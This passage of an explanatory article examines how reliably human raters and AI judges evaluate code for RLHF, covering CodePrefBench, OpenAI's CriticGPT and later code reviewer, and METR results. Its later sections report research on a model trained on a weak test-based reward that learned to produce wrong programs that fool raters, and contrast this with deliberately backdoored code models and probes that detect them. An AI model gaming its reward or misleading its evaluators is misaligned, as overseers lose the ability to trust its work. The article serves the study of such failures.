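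Some of the developers' errors were systematic. In one correctness pair, the task was to count the lower-case letters with odd character codes, and all three developers overlooked the word "lower-case". In another, the wrong program failed only when the input was zero, and the developers could not tell the two programs apart.

How much the vote of three helped depends on how often developers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, and leaving ties aside, a majority of three would be right with probability

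$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of one developer. Setting this to 0.849 gives $p \approx 0.755$, so a dataset with one label per pair would be about nine points less accurate than the panel. If the developers mostly shared their mistakes, a single one would do almost as well as three.

### Confidence, time and cost

The developers always rated their confidence "high" or "very high". They chose "very high" for 31.8% of the correctness ratings, 19.2% of the security ratings and 11.3% of the speed ratings. So they claimed very high confidence more often on security, where they saw a difference in only a quarter of the pairs, than on speed. A developer can feel sure that two programs are equally safe and be mistaken, so filtering labels by the rater's stated confidence would keep most of these errors.

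According to their notes, the developers were more confident about correctness partly because they could test the programs by hand, whereas speed and security were hard to judge without specialist knowledge. The 84.9% therefore reflects both reading the code and running it, and the study does not separate the two. Developers who only read the code might well have scored lower.

Each developer took 7.8 minutes per task on average, with 6.8 for correctness and about 9 for speed and security. That is around a hundred times as long as Christiano's raters spent on a pair of video clips. Three developers together spent 23.4 minutes on a pair, which Liu and colleagues estimate would cost $6.1 at California's minimum wage. Experienced programmers usually earn far more. Even at the minimum wage, comparing 33,000 pairs, one for each prompt that InstructGPT's contractors ranked, would take almost 13,000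 hours and cost about $200,000.

### AI judges in 2024 and since

The language models of 2024 did clearly worse than the developers on correctness. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored highest at 68.9%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.8%, and four small models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. But all ten larger models beat the developers on speed, scoring 76% to 81%, and on security, scoring 71% to more than 99%.

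The security scores are near-perfect largely because many of the insecure programs use a function with a bad reputation, such as Python's "exec", which runs any text it receives as code. A model trained on enough warnings about "exec" can pick the other program in the pair without working out how an attack would work. Liu and colleagues describe this part of the benchmark as relatively easy for models.

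When judging correctness, the developers tended to miss a detail of the request, while the models misunderstood how the whole function worked. In one pair, both programs were meant to extend a piece of text to the shortest possible palindrome, and they differed only in the line that set the direction of a search. The developers all chose correctly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 chose the wrong program and justified the choice with false statements about what the code did.

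Those correctness scores are now out of date. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harder pairs of AI-written programs for programming contest problems. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct program 58% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newer models that reason at length before they answer, reached 82%. Even these newer models' accuracy could shift by as much as 14% when the two programs swapped places.

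In later tests, models judged one program at a time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet often rejected correct code when they could not run tests. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, averaged that study's results and repeated the study in November 2026 with six current models, among them GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, the current models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. Many of the rejected programs labeled correct turned out to be faulty, and with corrected labels the share of correct programs rejected fell to 3.7%.

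A little arithmetic makes these verdicts comparable with CodePrefBench. If a judge accepts a share $a$ of wrong programs (the false positive rate) and rejects a share $r$ of correct ones, and two equal verdicts count as a tie worth half a point, the score on pairs is

$$1 - \frac{a + r}{2}$$

The averages for the earlier models were $a = 0.115$ and $r = 0.419$, which gives 73%. The six current models would score 94%, or 98% with corrected labels, compared with the developers' 84.9%. The comparison is loose because Farrag's programs come only partly from the same exercises and have different bugs. The exercises have also been public for years, so their solutions may have been in the models' training data. Still, the developers' 16-point lead over the best model of 2024 has very likely disappeared for short functions like these.

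How well a model judges speed and security depends on how developers train it. Paul and colleagues tested more than 40 existing reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, including 173 of CodePrefBench's security pairs. One of the best existing models, Athene-RM-70B, chose the better program in 88% of the correctness pairs, 78% of the security pairs and 67% of the speed pairs. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model built for code, scored 50% on security. Paul and colleagues then trained their own models on more than 350,000 pairs, most of which came with a statement of the quality to judge. The largest reached 94% on correctness, 95% on security and 85% on speed.

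This suggests that the weakness of the earlier reward models came largely from their training data. Programs contain more evidence about speed and security than ordinary preference labels capture. The new scores call for caution, though, because many of the pairs come from programmers' recorded changes to public code, which AI models classified by purpose. The ground truth is therefore often a programmer's intention to make the code safer, without proof that the change succeeded.

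### Comments that make wrong code look right

Liu's team also trained their own judges with a method called CodeFavor, which produces training pairs without human raters. Some pairs come from programmers' changes to existing code, on the assumption that the later version is usually better. For the rest, a weak model writes a program, and a stronger model criticises and revises it. The resulting judges, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, averaged 74% to 78% over the three categories, while the developers averaged 73.2%. The developers came out behind only because they declared many ties on security. On correctness, the trained judges reached only 57% to 62%.

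The judges learned from code without comments. When the team put the comments back into the test programs, accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one judge and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another, while accuracy in judging speed and security hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models favour text like their own and that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing.

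Jiang and colleagues did not find this effect. In their experiment, removing comments slightly lowered the average accuracy of 12 AI judges, from 70.3% to 69.3%. The make-up of the pairs may explain the difference. In CodePrefBench, a person wrote every correct program and a model wrote every wrong one, so the comments may have made the wrong program look better. In Jiang's pairs, models wrote both programs, and a comment could help the judge follow the code without favouring either. Neither experiment measured how comments affect human raters.

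### What preference labels do measure

A rater can still have good reasons to prefer one program when both work. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair are meant to solve the problem, and they differ mainly in one trait: the amount of commenting, the division into small functions, readability, or computational complexity (how quickly the time or memory needed grows with the input). Three raters, from a group of 73 people with a background in software engineering, scored each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no midpoint. The raters also saw a note describing how the two programs differed.

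Any two raters of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If people picked the six ratings at random with equal probability, the expected difference would be

$$\frac{6^2 - 1}{3 \times 6} \approx 1.94$$

The raters differed by an average of 1.93 on commenting, close to the 1.94 expected if they had chosen ratings at random. That benchmark is rough, because real raters do not use all six ratings equally often. They agreed most on readability, where they differed by 1.49. The raters could recognize the trait they were judging but disagreed about whether they liked it. To qualify, each had to identify the trait correctly in eight out of eight test pairs.

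Labels on such pairs reflect the raters' taste and working habits. In an earlier survey by Mokhova and colleagues, 25 engineers confirmed that company and project requirements influence all four traits. A reward model that averages over raters loses this context. If half the raters want many comments and half want few, it learns that comments don't matter, even though they matter to both groups.

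Raters also give these labels quickly. In a pilot, people labeled about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, while a correctness label in CodePrefBench took 6.8 minutes. A company that pays raters by the task and sets a fast pace will get labels about style, whatever its instructions ask for.

A pair of programs designed to differ in one trait can also differ in others. One problem asked for the most valuable selection of items under a weight limit, along with its total value. The first program tried every combination, which becomes impractical as the number of items grows. The second used a much faster method but did not return the chosen items, as the first did. Two of the three raters leaned towards the slow program. Nobody could tell from the label alone whether they had valued completeness or overlooked the running time.

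CodePrefBench's preference pairs show similar disagreement. To create them, Liu and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each of 309 tasks, chose the two whose text differed most, and asked three developers which they would use. They kept only the 145 pairs on which the developers did not contradict one another.

AI judges do not predict such choices well. Mittal and colleagues found that the best of 13 judges matched developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. In chat, for instance, the judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while the developers preferred shorter ones. Models' own preferences are also unstable. When Mokhova and colleagues asked a small version of GPT-5 to choose between two styles, first from a description and then from the code, the two answers matched only a quarter of the time.

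### Short functions and clear answers

The developers in CodePrefBench worked under favourable conditions. Every pair in the three measured categories has one better program, because the team left out ties. A model in training often writes two correct programs or two wrong ones, and when both are wrong, even a perfect rater can reward only the less faulty one. The programs are also short and self-contained, while real software, as Liu and colleagues note, depends on other files and outside libraries. The assistant answers that OpenAI pays reviewers to check can be much longer. The developers also had time to test the programs.

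The developers' 87% success rate on security comes from only about 54 pairs where they made a choice, and all the scores come from the same 18 people, whom the team describes as generalist programmers. Security specialists would probably have called far fewer pairs equal. A company that wants security labels could hire them, but it would pay well over $6.1 a pair.

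## OpenAI's paid code reviewers and the bugs they missed

OpenAI's paid code reviewers had far more time than the 18 developers but still missed many bugs that language models caught. McAleese and colleagues drew these reviewers from the pool of contractors who labelled ChatGPT's training data. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer, roughly seven times as long as a correctness label took in CodePrefBench. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, mostly because a task was broken or not in English.

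The reviewers each wrote a critique of one program rather than choosing between two, quoting passages from the code and explaining what was wrong with each. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model that writes such critiques, called a critic, could help its raters notice more problems. The idea had already worked on summaries, which are simpler than code. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique first.

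### Planting a bug

Nobody can count missed bugs without knowing where the bugs are. The team therefore paid contractors to edit bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written for real users' requests. One example in the paper starts from a function that makes a list of n empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changed the second line:

```python
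def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Both versions return [[], [], []] when n is 3, so a reviewer who prints the result sees no difference. But in the altered version, the three inner lists are all the same list, so adding 5 to the first makes all three [5]. To find the bug, a reviewer has to change one of the lists or already know this quirk of Python.

After planting a bug, the contractor described it as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran a critic on the altered code three times and tried to plant bugs that it missed at least once. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler. It also biased the comparison against the models, because contractors discarded bugs that a critic always caught but not bugs that people always caught.

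A second collection held natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. They came from answers that a rater had marked down during ordinary labelling and had clearly explained the fault in. Natural bugs are more realistic, but the collection favours people because it includes only bugs that a person had already found.

### A critic trained on raters' preferences

OpenAI used RLHF to train its critic, CriticGPT, starting from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as ChatGPT. For each altered program, the contractor who had planted the bug compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated on a seven-point scale whether each critique mentioned the bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. OpenAI then used the overall rankings as labels for the usual RLHF steps.

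This procedure could fail in the same way as RLHF for code, since a rater may prefer a critique that only sounds expert. The planted bug reduces that danger because the rater knows at least one bug that a good critique must mention. Raters agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated answers without a bug description, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did much worse in the team's automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent labels produced a worse reward model.

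Training alone made the critic cautious: it raised fewer false alarms but also left out some real problems. The team therefore added a search when the critic was in use. The critic writes four openings of a critique, each of which has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. The reward model picks the best two, the critic continues each in four ways with another quoted passage, and the process repeats until there have been four rounds. That produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates, and the program returns the one with the highest value of

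$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. A higher $\lambda$ gives longer critiques that catch more bugs and include more false complaints. At the setting that the team used for most results, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

### What people and models caught

All the versions of ChatGPT and CriticGPT that the team compared caught between 60% and 90% of the planted bugs. The human reviewers caught far fewer, but the paper shows the gap only in a bar chart without printed values. ChatGPT beat the reviewers when it was simply prompted for a critique, so the gap does not depend on CriticGPT's training on planted bugs. That training did help, and by a rough extrapolation, a model without it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few bugs as CriticGPT.

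Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. Some of this drop is because the natural bugs in the collection were ones people had already found.

McAleese and colleagues give three explanations for the reviewers' results, in order of importance. People working without a model made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to spot.

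The first explanation is partly about the measurement. Suppose each comment has an independent 30% chance of hitting the planted bug. One comment then catches it 30% of the time, while four comments catch it with probability

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

A reviewer who writes only one accurate comment will look much worse than a critic made to comment on four passages, even if their comments are equally good. The original ChatGPT answer may also have already had a bug. A reviewer who reported that bug but missed the planted one would count as having failed, though they would have been right to give the program a low rating. The share of planted bugs that reviewers missed therefore differs from their false positive rate and probably overstates how often they would have approved the faulty code.

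Missing knowledge is harder to dismiss because it causes systematic errors. A reviewer who doesn't know the quirk in the list example may read the line for an hour and see nothing wrong with it, and other reviewers with the same background will miss it too.

The models caught a larger share of bugs than people did, but their critiques also contained invented problems and trivial complaints much more often. CriticGPT made these mistakes less often than ChatGPT. On a path check like the one described earlier, CriticGPT correctly pointed out the danger of links and similarly named directories, but it also added an exaggerated warning about opening the file in read-only mode.

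The team also had reviewers edit critiques that CriticGPT had written. The reviewers often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. On natural bugs, a second contractor preferred them to an unassisted person's critique 60% of the time, about as often as contractors preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques. So the reviewers mainly removed false alarms, and there is little sign that they found bugs the model had missed.

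A model that only gives a score can miss bugs that a critic would describe. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A reward model also reduces a program to one number, so its score may leave out problems that the same underlying model could have described in words.

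### Answers first rated flawless

Planted bugs show what reviewers miss in altered code. To find what raters had missed in real training data, the team had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT answers that one rater had marked "flawless". Most of the answers were not code. When a critique identified a problem, the team asked contractors to look at the answer again with the critique in front of them.

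In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters assessed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The 24% covers only the flawless answers in which the critic reported a problem, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all the flawless answers were bad. If the critic had reported a problem in a quarter of them, serious problems would have been found in 0.25 × 24% = 6% of all the flawless answers, the same share that second raters found unaided. The critic would then have helped by showing which answers to check, which is useful when a company has millions of labels and can check only some of them. If it reported problems in most of the answers, it also revealed faults that a second rater would have missed without it.

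Neither figure rests on an independent check of who was right. A contractor who reads a confident complaint may accept it too easily, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems. But contractors rejected about three quarters of the critic's complaints or thought them too minor to matter much, so they were far from accepting everything. The audit is good evidence that code one rater labelled "flawless" can have serious faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

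### Twenty minutes without running the code

Most of these measurements concern critiques, but RLHF only requires raters to choose correctly between two answers. An experiment in the paper's appendix tested this directly and had the least encouraging result.

The team used programming contest problems similar to those in a collection that Google DeepMind had published. Each problem came with tests that served as ground truth. The team sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard problems and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors from the same pool then had up to 20 minutes to decide which program in each pair was correct, and they could not run either one. They saw a critique of each program in some trials and only the code in others.

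Accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. With enough sampling, McAleese and colleagues could build sets of pairs on which people struggled to tell passing programs from failing ones. The critiques gave the contractors a small, statistically insignificant advantage, and the team called the results "broadly negative".

This matters for preference labels because the contractors were doing a rater's real task under quite generous conditions. Twenty minutes is nearly three times as long as the developers in CodePrefBench took for a correctness label, and each pair was certain to contain one right and one wrong program. But contest problems are harder than the short exercises in CodePrefBench, and unlike the CodePrefBench developers, the contractors could not run the code. The experiment had no group with more time or the means to run programs, so its results don't show how much of the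 difficulty came from each restriction.

The published results give accuracy by difficulty, but do not show whether the contractors were guessing on the hard pairs or all making the same mistakes.

#### Why the critiques did not help

McAleese and colleagues suspect an imbalance in computing effort. If ChatGPT solved a problem once in every 100 attempts, the team would need 69 attempts for an even chance of getting one correct program, which the test suite then identified. The critic got one attempt at each program and had no tests. It was also an early version and did not use the search over 28 candidates. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a later version using that search would have done, and weaker evidence about current models.

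False alarms probably hurt more in this task as well. When a reviewer examines one program that certainly contains a bug, an extra complaint costs some time and little else. Here the contractor saw critiques of both programs and had to decide which complaints to believe. Suppose a critic reports a serious fault in a share $c$ of failing programs and in a share $h$ of passing ones. A rater who picks the program without a reported fault, and guesses when both or neither have one, will be right with probability

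$$\frac12 + \frac{c - h}{2}$$

If a critic reports faults in 90% of failing programs and 80% of passing ones, a rater who relies on it to choose between a passing and a failing program will be right 55% of the time. Testing a critic on planted bugs measures only something like $c$, the rate at which it reports faults in failing programs, so a critic can do very well on that test and still be almost useless for choosing between two programs. A rater who can check the critic's complaints will do better than this formula, but the contractors had neither the time nor the tools to check them thoroughly.

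### From better critiques to better models

OpenAI hoped that better critiques would lead to better labels, and that better labels would lead to a model that writes better code. The research covers the first step and part of the second. McAleese and colleagues did not train one ChatGPT on labels from assisted raters and another on labels from unassisted raters to compare their code, because this would have been too expensive. They assumed that raters who catch more bugs will produce a better model, but noted that a critic may introduce its own biases, and that a consistent bias in the labels could make the trained model worse.

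If a critic always objects to code that lacks error handling, assisted raters will mark that code down even where error handling serves no purpose, and the policy will learn to add it everywhere. Unassisted raters would have disagreed with one another about whether it was needed. Nobody has shown that CriticGPT caused this kind of bias, but the comparison of critiques could not have revealed it.

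The planted bugs also limit the conclusions. They were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural ones, and they made up most of the training data. CriticGPT without the search learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted, which made it relatively weaker on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest that future work train models to insert bugs that look more like the mistakes models make.

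The programs were also short, with the altered answers averaging about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 95% of them under about 700. None of the tasks involved several files, and the team did not study bugs spread over many parts of a program, where no single quoted passage contains the mistake. OpenAI added in its announcement that some tasks may be too complex for even an expert with a model's help to evaluate correctly.

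### A reviewer with the whole code base

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had a reviewer that could handle much larger programs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it as part of two programming models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the paper, CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. Earlier automatic reviewers usually saw only the proposed changes and a little of the surrounding code. The new one can search all of a project's files and run code.

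In tests with GPT-5, this access helped the reviewer catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. It also reviewed every proposed change inside OpenAI, and Trębacz and colleagues report that it had prevented several critical failures there.

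The reviewer's comments led to revisions 53% of the time when a person had written the code change, and 46% of the time when OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written all of it. The lower rate could mean that more of the comments on Codex's code were wrong, or that people are less inclined to revise code they did not write. A revision also does not prove that there was a bug, since some people will make a harmless change just to settle the matter.

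In a second, more direct comparison, the team took bugs in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer model had reported and people had confirmed, then measured how many the new reviewer found with different amounts of computation. Even with little computation, it found a large share of the serious bugs, which supports the view that checking code can take less computation than writing it. But it consistently found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and the share for Codex-written code fell faster as the computation was reduced.

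Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may be harder to verify. One possible reason is that the same underlying model both writes and reviews the code. If it misunderstands a library function while writing a program, it may well misunderstand the function again while reviewing it. The team watches for this, and for the possibility that the model learns to get around its own checks. They judged that the reviewer remained similarly effective on model-written and human-written code and that oversight had not meaningfully weakened. That judgement is hard to confirm from outside because the collection of known bugs, like the natural bugs of 2024, cannot include any that the earlier reviewer missed.

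### Why a checker for training needs a different balance

A programmer will stop reading an automatic reviewer that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted that the deployed reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They write the value of a comment as the expected benefit of a correct one, minus the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false one. With $p$ for the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ for what a correct comment saves, $V$ for the cost of verifying it and $F$ for the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth making if

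$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose verifying a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 10 minutes, through lost time and trust. Then a comment on a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right, while a style comment that would save 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

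In training, an automatic check turns its findings into a reward and no programmer reads the comments, so nobody spends time on verification and a single false alarm does little damage. If $V$ is zero and $F$ is one minute, the threshold for the hour-long bug drops below 2%. A checker used in training should therefore report nearly everything it suspects, and Trębacz and colleagues consider some oversensitivity acceptable there. Such a checker can also receive extra information about the task, including exactly what the program is supposed to do, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

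The same model with the same settings would therefore do badly either as a reward for training or as a checker of programmers' work. A reviewer that rarely flags problems would miss many bugs when used as a reward, and the policy would learn that it isn't penalized for them. An oversensitive one would give programmers too many complaints to deal with.

An oversensitive checker can also harm training if its false alarms follow a pattern. Rejecting correct programs at random shrinks the difference in reward between good and bad code, as random labelling errors do. If the checker instead keeps rejecting one unusual but correct way of writing a program, the policy will stop using it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to pass its checker may write overly cautious or stylised code.

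### Reviewers and models in 2026

The contractors in 2024 were reviewing code from a model of the GPT-4 generation, and models have improved a great deal since. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that public models' abilities at work relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people took to do it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed that the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and its update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

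The 2024 reviewers missed bugs partly because they lacked specialist knowledge. A company could try to fix that by hiring better programmers, but this works only as long as it can find people who know more about the task than the model does. Models' progress therefore limits this remedy. It does not establish that skilled programmers can no longer review models' code, because a person can still judge work that they could not have produced.

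The results were worse where success is hard to check automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported that its models did less well on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. Models are improving on hard-to-check work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

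Models do best where a program's success can be measured automatically, but in those cases developers can use the measurement as the reward and need raters less. They depend on raters most for qualities that no test captures, such as whether a design will be easy to extend or whether the program does what the user meant. An AI critic's advice about those qualities is harder to check, and there are no planted bugs to show whether the rater was right to take it.

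## A model rewarded for passing the simple tests people write

McAleese and colleagues measured how many bugs reviewers missed, but not whether training on people's judgements makes the remaining bugs harder to find. RLHF could have this effect, because the policy gets many thousands of attempts at passing a check, and a wrong program that passes earns as much reward as a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on writing programs and answering questions about long passages. People accepted the model's wrong programs much more often after the model was trained, even though they could run the code.

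Wen and colleagues call this U-Sophistry, with "U" for "unintended" by the developers. The model becomes better at convincing people it is right without being right more often. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by training a model to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues call that I-Sophistry, with "I" for "intended", and doubt that findings from those experiments apply to ordinary training.

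### Two easy tests as the reward

The programming problems came from APPS, a public collection in which each problem has an average of 34 unit tests. A program can earn three different rewards:

| Reward | What it represents | A program earns it if |
|---|---|---|
| $R^*$ | correctness | it passes all of the problem's tests |
| $R^{\text{human}}$ | human judgement | a rater with ten minutes thinks it is correct |
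| $R^{\text{train}}$ | the proxy reward used in training | it passes the problem's two easiest tests |

Developers want $R^*$, usually measure $R^{\text{human}}$, and train on $R^{\text{train}}$ because they cannot have a person judge every attempt. For programming, Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule to imitate the raters.

To decide what to reward, the researchers ran a pilot and watched how people checked programs. The raters often relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, averaging 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two tests that the most programs from the starting model had passed.

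Wen and colleagues later found that this proxy reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49, so two easy tests predicted a rater's verdict better than actual correctness did.

Two raters' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63. Wen and colleagues point out that this is only slightly above the proxy's 0.59, but the comparison flatters the proxy, because the second rater makes random errors too. If each verdict combines an opinion that raters share with an independent error, a perfect measure of the shared opinion would have a correlation with a single verdict of

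$$\sqrt{0.63} \approx 0.79$$

The two tests therefore miss a good deal of what the raters had in common, perhaps including what they noticed by reading the code.

The team started from DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate the human-written solutions to 2,148 APPS problems. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems to increase the proxy reward.

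### Ten students with ten minutes per program

To judge the programs, the team hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. Each judged ten programs as a trial. The team then kept ten people, dropping those whose evaluations looked like ChatGPT had written them or whose tests were so careless that they used the wrong input format.

These ten raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program correctly solved a problem. They could write tests and run the code, but did not know whether the program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The team disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into a chatbot. The study covered 250 problems, and no rater saw the same problem twice.

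The question-answering half followed a similar plan, with 35 raters who had three minutes per answer. It used two reward models, a general one trained on users' votes between chatbots and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions.

| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
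| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but a developer who tracked only human approval of the programs would have seen a gain of 14 points.

For programming, simple algebra shows where the extra approvals went. Let $c$ be the share of programs that are correct and $t$ the share of correct programs that raters approve. Approving a wrong program adds equally to the approval rate and the error rate, so those cases cancel when one subtracts the two:

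$$\text{approval} - \text{error} = c\,t - c\,(1-t) = c\,(2t-1)$$

Approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so the difference between them barely changed. Since $c$ also barely changed, $t$ must have stayed about the same, and nearly all the additional approvals were of wrong programs.

The false positive rate covers only problems that both versions of the model failed, so a change in the mix of problems cannot explain the rise. There were roughly 100 such problems, and raters accepted about 18 more wrong programs after training. Nine of the ten raters made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few raters the average increase was barely significant (p = 0.049).

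Lack of effort does not explain the result. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs. Both times were close to the 600-second limit, so more time might have helped.

The raters' pay may have affected how readily they approved a program. A correct verdict earned $9 if the rater claimed to be certain and $4 if they claimed 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 with certainty and $2 at 75% confidence, and "unsure" always earned $2. A rater who had no idea could therefore expect $5 by guessing with certainty, $3 by guessing at 75% confidence, and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure", and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability. The study counted "unsure" as a rejection, so paying more for that answer might have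 turned some mistaken approvals into rejections.

After the model was trained, raters mistakenly approved more of its programs, but they gave most of these additional approvals with 75% confidence rather than certainty. Wen and colleagues suspect that the raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program bug-free.

### How the programs changed

Before reinforcement learning, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, the wrong programs that Wen and colleagues examined could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. The model had never seen those tests, but they resembled the easy ones it had been rewarded for passing.

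The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more branches and nested loops, and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that each handle part of a task. A rater who cannot follow a program has to rely on tests, and these programs were likely to pass them.

One problem gave a list of 1s and −1s and asked, for many ranges of positions, whether rearranging the list could make the numbers in that range add up to zero. The starting model put its decision in a short function that compared only two numbers from each range, and raters could easily see the mistake. The trained model wrote one long block of code with nested loops and no helper functions. This code passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

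The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding these crashes improved the programs, but it also left raters without a quick sign that a program might be wrong in other ways.

Training can make a model's wrong programs more likely to pass the tests even if the model doesn't aim to fool anyone. Suppose that, for some problem, the starting model writes a correct program 20% of the time, a wrong program that passes the two easy tests 30% of the time, and a program that fails them the other 50%. All programs that pass earn the same reward, so ideal training removes the ones that fail and keeps the ratio of correct to wrong programs among the rest at 2 to 3. The model ends up writing 40% correct programs and 60% wrong ones. A rater who runs the same two tests would have accepted 37.5% of the wrong programs before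 training and would accept all of them afterwards.

Correctness doubles in this example but barely rose in the experiment. When the starting model never solves a problem, training can only replace programs that fail the easy tests with wrong programs that pass them. This was probably true of many APPS problems for a model with 7 billion parameters. It is harder to explain why the programs became more complex, since the two-test reward neither favours nor penalizes readable code.

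### Training on all the tests

Wen and colleagues also trained a model that earned a reward only if its program passed all of a problem's tests. Raters judged its answers to 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, while approval and the false positive rate increased much less than with the two-test reward. The raters also became more confident in their verdicts on programs, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

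This control run is the best evidence that the weak reward caused the damage. If reinforcement learning made programs more misleading regardless of the reward, the model trained on all the tests should have misled raters about as much as the one trained on the weak reward. The run also shows that the team's training code could improve correctness when the reward depended on correctness. The comparison covers fewer problems than the main study, and the paper charts the results without separately testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

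The wrong programs were also hard to detect from the model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had built a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to catch flawed code from a model trained to write it in response to a trigger. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model and found it little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model trained to respond to a trigger has an internal signal for when to write bad code, while a model that has only learned to pass easy tests may have no such signal and may not distinguish its wrong programs from its correct ones at all.

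### Weak tests are not preference labels

In the programming half of the paper, no human judgement entered the reward directly, although the title mentions RLHF. The team used people's testing habits to design a rule that ran two tests on each program. Compared with training on preference labels, this could make the problem better or worse.

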